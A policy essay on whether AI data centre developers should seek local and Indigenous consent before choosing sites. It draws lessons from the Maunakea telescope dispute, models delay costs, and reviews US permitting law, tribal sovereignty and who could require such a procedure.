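Some people back local refusals because they want AI to slow down. Unlike software, which crosses borders easily, a training cluster needs a building, a grid connection and usually somebody's permission. Opponents who see no prospect of strong national rules can therefore still win a zoning vote. They can also argue that nobody asked the rest of the world to consent to AI, so a community that refuses a data centre does not wrong outsiders and may benefit them. ITIF, which takes the other side, describes data centres as a proxy for AI and for unpopular technology companies, and calls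 water "a convenient hook" for wider opposition.

Critics reply that a refused project usually goes somewhere else. If developers need 40 sites and 100 are suitable, 50 refusals still leave them enough sites to build without delay. The computers would probably end up abroad or in places with less money for lawyers. A council voting on a rezoning also can't tell whether a cluster will train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions, and a company short of power might well cut back on answering questions to protect training.

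Refusals start to slow AI only when good sites run short. The shortage of grid connections suggests that this could happen, but the effect would be modest. The IEA projects that data centre electricity use will grow by about 14% a year to 2030. If refusals removed a tenth of the total, the industry would reach any given level about nine months late, and more efficient chips could make up some of that delay. The IEA's updated projection is still close to the one it made in 2025, so opposition had not visibly changed projected growth by the time of the update. Someone who thinks that safety researchers badly need time might consider a nine-month delay well worth having.

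A host community that refuses a data centre to slow AI gives up the whole $50 million in the example, while any benefit from slower AI is shared among eight billion people. Few communities will make that sacrifice unless they also dislike the building. People who hope local refusals will slow AI therefore depend largely on complaints about noise, secrecy and water. A developer that dealt with all three could win over many of their allies without making its models any safer.

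## Whether the same procedure could govern AI data centres

Local consent can't settle how much risk the world should take with AI, but it could settle where a data centre goes. Someone who thinks developers should learn from Maunakea might argue:

1. The TMT stalled largely because Native Hawaiians had not consented to it.
2. If its backers had asked before choosing the mountain, they would have got either a yes that people accepted or a cheaper no.
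3. AI data centres are like telescopes in the ways that matter for consent.
4. A company can ask for consent early and still build a data centre at the pace it needs.

If all four are true, the developer of an AI data centre should ask for consent before choosing a site, and loses little by doing so.

### What the telescope supports

The lack of consent explains the delays of 2015 and 2019 much better than it explains the present one, because the TMT has also run short of money. The TMT's partners couldn't agree to accept Spain's financial offer even for La Palma, where there was no blockade, according to the Canary Islands' astrophysics institute, IAC (2026). But the argument requires only that a lack of consent can stop a facility that has a permit and crews waiting, as it did during the 2019 blockade.

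A request for consent in 2008 would probably have been refused, but the backers could still have accepted that refusal at little cost. The request is much less likely to have produced consent that people accepted.

The telescope's backers might also have waited years without hearing yes or no, because Native Hawaiians had no government that could speak for them. If the backers had taken that silence as permission, they would have ended up in much the same dispute. A procedure for data centres therefore needs a rule that treats silence as refusal.

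### How far data centres resemble telescopes

Consent is a good way to choose sites when most of the burden falls near the site, someone there can give or refuse consent, and the developer can go elsewhere. AI data centres fit this description fairly well. Their noise, land use and some of their water use are local. Tribal and town councils can vote on a proposal, whereas Native Hawaiians have no comparable body to decide for them, so data centre developers seldom face that problem. A training cluster needs power, land and fibre, which are easier to find than the steady air a telescope needs, so one refusal seldom has to end a project.

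However, limited access to power is making good sites scarcer. *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found developers increasingly choose sites by how soon they can get electricity. In areas with little spare capacity, they commonly wait four to seven years for a new grid connection. A company that can get power at a site within two years won't easily give it up for one where it would have to wait six.

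The laboratory also counted 32.2 gigawatts of proposed data centres in Pennsylvania, where only 1.5 gigawatts are running. Developers will probably never build much of that, since most of the state's proposals have no identified end user. If every proposal required a full consent procedure, communities would spend months judging projects that would never be built. Few peoples face speculative telescope proposals, so a procedure for data centres needs an additional safeguard against speculators.

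The procedure could govern only where a company puts a training cluster. Governments would still have to regulate the training, since a host community can't consent on behalf of people elsewhere.

Many data centres stand beside communities that aren't Indigenous. An Indigenous people's right to refuse comes from self-determination, but a township's comes from zoning powers that the state gave it and can take back. The argument for letting a township refuse has to rest on something else, perhaps that a few thousand residents bear the noise while nearly all the customers live elsewhere. The same steps can still serve both kinds of community, but because the township's argument is weaker, a state could reasonably overrule it for reasons that wouldn't justify overruling a tribe on its own land.

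### A procedure for a one-gigawatt campus

The procedure below borrows from Canada's search for a nuclear waste site and from Cosmic Explorer's plans. The times are rough estimates for a host that already has a working government.

| Stage | Who acts | What it produces | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | Developer | Published requirements, and a list of communities willing to talk | 2–3 months |
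| Independent advisers | Hosts choose them, developer pays | An engineer, a lawyer and a tax specialist for each host | 1–2 months |
| Disclosure and negotiation | Developer and hosts | Figures for power, water, noise and tax, and a draft agreement | 4–6 months |
| Decision | Each host, by its own rules | A yes or no to the draft | 2–3 months |
| Binding agreement | Developer and chosen host | A signed contract and a removal bond | 1–2 months |
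| Fresh consent | Operator asks, host decides | A new yes or no to expansion or a change of use | 3–6 months each time |

The first five stages add up to between 10 and 16 months.

In an open call, the developer publishes roughly how much land and power it needs and by when, the most water it would use, and the kind of work the computers would do. Any community may reply, and a reply commits it only to talks. Canada found the first volunteer for its nuclear waste repository in a similar way. The developer also respects tribes like the Seminole Nation, whose moratorium bars even inquiries, by approaching only communities that have come forward.

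Some communities may volunteer to host a data centre despite widespread opposition. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reports polling in which 71% of Americans would oppose a data centre near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. But a developer needs only one host, and people may respond differently to a specific offer than to the general idea. The Woodland Cree are planning their own data centre. Todd Malan of the data centre company QTS told the Payne Institute that the challenge is convincing developers and their biggest customers that tribal land has advantages.

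A mayor could also reply without consulting a neighbouring reservation. In Canada, the township volunteered about two years before the First Nation became involved. It would be better to accept a reply only if every Indigenous people whose land, water or treaty rights the campus would affect also agrees to talk.

The developer should fund each host's advisers through a third party, such as a university or a community foundation, so that it can't cut off an adviser it dislikes. If advice cost $2 million for each host, a developer talking to five hosts would pay $10 million. That is a small sum for a campus of this size, but it would deter a speculator with no tenant and no financing.

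The developer has good reason to keep several hosts in the talks until they vote. If each host has a 40% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that none agrees is 60% with one host and about 8% (0.6⁵) with five.

**Disclosure.** The developer gives its name and the type of user in the open call. Within two months of the start of talks, it tells each host the expected load, the cooling design, the sources of water and power, and any tax break it is seeking. It provides final figures at least 90 days before the vote. If it changes a figure that matters, the 90 days start again. The contract sets limits on anything the developer still doesn't know.

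**The decision.** The host votes on the text of a finished agreement, because a vote on the general idea of a data centre would leave the terms to whoever negotiated them afterwards. In a tribe, the council may decide, or the constitution may call for a referendum. In a township, the board or the voters may decide. Where a campus would affect both a reservation and a town, both have to agree, as in Canada, so that neither can outvote the other. The developer promises in the open call that it won't sue over a refusal or come back with the same project for, say, five years. Such a promise would have ruled out the developer's lawsuit against Saline Township, Michigan, after the township refused a data centre.

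The agreement limits power, water and noise, and requires the owner to publish its meter readings. It sets penalties in advance, so the host doesn't have to prove its losses in court after each breach. It also has to bind anyone who buys the campus, or the developer could sell to a company that never agreed to the terms.

More power, a different use or a new type of tenant needs fresh consent from the host. If the host refuses, the campus continues to operate at its agreed size. The agreement should also bar the developer from preparing for a second phase before the host consents to it, because a developer that has installed a two-gigawatt substation for a one-gigawatt campus will press very hard for the second gigawatt.

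A removal bond is a promise by an insurer or bank to pay for clearing the site if the owner can't. This matters most when the owner is a shell company with no other assets. Suppose clearing the site would cost $100 million today and the owner leaves in 30 years. If costs rise by 3% a year, the bill will be about $243 million, and a bond fixed at today's price would cover only about two-fifths of it. The two sides should therefore reset the amount every few years. The AI Now Institute notes that the settlement in Saline includes a decommissioning fund. Daniel and colleagues say the plans they make with Indigenous nations may cover an observatory's removal and the return of the land to its natural state.

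### What the delay costs the developer

The obvious objection is that AI companies can't wait. A simple model shows when waiting would pay. Let D be the cost of a month's delay, m the number of extra months, and L the loss from a late block, meaning a refusal or dispute that stops the project after the developer has committed to the site. Let p be the chance of a late block if the developer doesn't ask early, and q the chance if it does. Early consent then pays the developer if

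D × m < (p − q) × L.

In a hypothetical case where a month's delay costs $30 million and the procedure adds nine months, the delay costs $270 million. If blocking the project late would cost $2 billion, early consent has to lower the chance of that by 13.5 percentage points to break even (270 ÷ 2,000), for example from 20% to 6.5%. If the initial chance was only 10%, the developer would lose money even if the procedure removed the risk completely.

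The real chance that a project will be blocked is very uncertain. Data Center Watch's figure for the first half of 2026 is 106 projects, which is less than the sum of its two quarterly counts and includes delays as well as blocks. With the example's figures, seeking consent early saves money where fierce opposition is already likely and loses money in most other places.

The answer depends heavily on how long the delay lasts and how much it costs. This table shows how much the chance of a late block must fall for the developer to break even, again assuming a loss of $2 billion.

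| Extra months | Delay costs $30 million a month | Delay costs $100 million a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 points | 10 points |
| 9 | 13.5 points | 45 points |
| 18 | 27 points | 90 points |

A company that thinks each month is worth $100 million will rarely accept a nine-month delay on financial grounds. It might well accept two months, and in many places the procedure needn't add more than that. If a data centre campus has to wait four years for power, its host community can spend one of those years deciding without delaying the project.

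The overlap has limits. Utilities usually want to know where a large customer will build, and often ask for a deposit, before they start work on a connection, so a developer that applies before the host has answered is already committing itself to the site. It could apply at several sites at once, but that would fill the queue with requests for campuses it will never build. A developer with its own gas plant may not have to wait for the grid, so most of the nine months could be real delay.

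Developers who avoid the public aren't always quick, either. In Boyce, Louisiana, 16 months passed between the first non-disclosure agreements and the local board's approval. That would have been enough time for the first five stages in the table, though the company presumably used some of it for engineering it would have needed anyway.

The sum counts only the developer's money, and a people's right to refuse doesn't depend on it.

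### Federal orders and laws to speed up permits

US federal policy has been moving towards fewer permitting steps. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), covers AI data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand. Under the order, agencies must look for exemptions from environmental review that could help these projects, and must offer the projects financial support. Federal funding for less than half of a project's cost would normally not trigger a review. The Interior and Energy departments must also offer sites on federal land, "after consultation with industry".

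The order doesn't mention tribes or host communities. It leaves existing laws in force, so where those laws apply, agencies still have to consult tribes about historic places. But with fewer federal reviews, a host community would have less independent information, and the developer would have to disclose more to make up for it.

Congress went further with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which the president signed on 3 December 2026 (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). The law tightens deadlines for environmental reviews and gives developers more protection from lawsuits. But Liu, Thornton and Stock point out in *Data Center Opponents Won’t Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (2026) that the vast majority of data centre projects are on private land, where developers need approval from state and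 local authorities.

The law therefore mostly leaves room for a consent procedure, but by speeding up the approval of power lines, it could shorten the time a host has to decide. It also weakens states' power to delay some interstate power lines, so a host might agree freely to a campus while people along the line to it have less say than before.

Parts of the law could help hosts. It promises local authorities technical help in assessing projects, but the details are unclear, and a government that wants data centres built quickly may not give independent advice. The law also directs regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and grid upgrades. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports an estimate that they could pay about $55 billion towards transmission over ten years, about $35 billion more than under the previous policy. The estimate comes from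 the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors. These payments would address one of residents' main complaints, but not those about noise or water.

For tribes, the effect depends on who controls the land. Johansson reports in *BAAJA and Tribal Sovereignty After Enactment* (2026) that the law expands tribes' authority to lease their land and lets some tribal environmental reviews replace case-by-case federal approvals. A tribe that wanted a data centre could therefore answer an open call faster. On land they don't control, tribes have less protection than before, because the law narrows which federal actions trigger consultation under the National Historic Preservation Act and which effects on a historic place count as adverse.

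The National Congress of American Indians (NCAI, 2026) objects that Congress passed the law without working with tribes and over their united opposition. It says the changes weaken consultation and threaten sacred sites. The Senate has since passed some technical corrections, which the House was considering on the day of the signing, but NCAI finds them inadequate.

Before the vote, City Journal's *Native American Tribes Want Permitting Reform, Too* (2026) argued that the debate had largely ignored tribes that stood to benefit from the bill. Some tribes probably will benefit. But Buffalo's Fire's *'Oil and gas' tribes begin voicing opposition to BAAJA* (2026) reported that the MHA Nation and the Northern Arapaho Tribe, which both have oil and gas interests, also opposed the bill and wanted it to include tribal consultation. Their opposition is hard to dismiss because tribes like these have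 the most to gain from faster permits.

Native Hawaiians are in a weaker position than a tribe with a reservation. They have a sacred place on state-controlled land, so they gain nothing from easier leasing of tribal land, and they could lose some of the consultation they had.

### Who could require the procedure

States could do the most, because so many projects need approval from a state or county. A legislature could refuse permits to any campus above 100 megawatts that had no signed agreement with its hosts. Governors can do less alone. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania issued an executive order after his data centre proposal stalled in the legislature (Zimmermann, 2026, *Shapiro signs executive order restricting data center development*), but the order doesn't bind townships or counties. Liu and colleagues report that newly elected Democratic governors in at least nine states campaigned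 on pausing or restricting data centres. Any state that pauses them will need rules for when the pause ends.

States have much less power over federal land, which is generally exempt from local zoning. The AI Now Institute wants Congress to fix this by making rejection the default for any data centre on federal land that would use local water or power lines without state and local approval.

A tribe can already require the procedure on land it controls by publishing its terms for talks. On other land it has to rely on persuasion, as the Cherokee Nation does on most of its reservation.

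Lenders can require consent for projects that no tribe or state controls. Under the International Finance Corporation's Performance Standard 7, a borrower must obtain free, prior and informed consent if its project would harm land under traditional ownership or customary use, move people off such land, or seriously damage their most important cultural heritage. The borrower must document both the process and the agreement, which need not be unanimous. Banks that sign the Equator Principles, a voluntary framework, apply the corporation's standards to large project loans, and since 2020 they have also been expected to check projects in wealthy countries against Performance Standard 7.

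This would apply to few American data centres. The corporation lends only in developing countries, four of the largest American banks left the Equator Principles in 2024, and the biggest technology companies can build with their own cash or ordinary bonds. By the time a bank examines a loan, the borrower has usually chosen the site and applied for its permits, so the bank can require consent but can't easily make the borrower get it early. A borrower that expects this requirement may seek consent sooner.

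Utilities could require a signed host agreement before reserving power for a large customer. This rule would apply to every developer that needs the grid, though a campus with its own gas plant could avoid it. It would also remove some speculative requests from the queue for power. But utilities generally have to treat customers alike, so most would need their regulator's permission.

Public funders have similar leverage. NSF will assess the TMT's progress on community engagement before the final design review, but engagement is a much lower standard than consent. TIO could perhaps meet that standard by holding many meetings, even if the people who attended refused consent.

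The AI companies that rent the computers may have the most leverage over developers, because a developer without a tenant eventually has to find one. If a large AI company announced that it would rent only from campuses whose hosts had agreed under a procedure like this, speculative developers would have to use the procedure or give up that customer. Companies' existing commitments are much narrower. Amazon has stopped circulating non-disclosure agreements about pending projects, and Microsoft has given them up with local governments. Both changes make disclosure easier, but a company can disclose its plans fully and still not accept a host's refusal. A company can also quietly drop a voluntary commitment, so a host should get the promise in an enforceable contract.

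### Would projects move to weaker communities?

One objection is that if a community insists on the full procedure, a developer may go to another, often poorer, community that asks for nothing. This objection holds if only some places adopt the procedure. Towns with lawyers and active residents would probably adopt it first, and the rest would receive more of the projects that nobody else wanted.

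The current system has the same fault, though. Liu and colleagues count at least 17 total bans among the local measures that American voters passed in November 2026. Some of the projects those towns would have hosted will now go to places that never voted. A consent procedure would let some of the same towns accept a project on terms they found acceptable, which a total ban rules out. It would probably push fewer projects onto weaker communities than bans do.

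Advisers help a poor host understand an offer, but they don't reduce the host's poverty. Jacob Hochard, an economist at the University of Wyoming, told Liu and colleagues that he expected developers to offer more to avoid an "effective social veto". He mentioned visible benefits, such as paved roads or a new school. Such offers will win the most support in places that most need them. A state could respond by setting minimum terms for water, noise and removal that no host may waive, so that communities compete only on rent and other benefits. It could also publish every agreement so that future hosts know what others received.

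Minimum terms set by a state could take away a town's only advantage over richer places. A town with plenty of water, for example, might want to offer more of it than the state allows. Tribes could fairly object that a state has no right to set terms on their land at all. It would make more sense for tribes to agree on minimum terms among themselves, which would also make it harder for a developer to get them to compete by offering weaker terms.

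State rules also don't apply abroad. If enough American states required consent, some developers would build in other countries, and a treaty wouldn't necessarily protect the people living there. Brazil has ratified Convention 169, but the Anacé complaint still made no progress in a year. An AI company could apply the procedure to every campus it rents, in Brazil as well as Pennsylvania, but its competitors could still build wherever residents were easiest to ignore.
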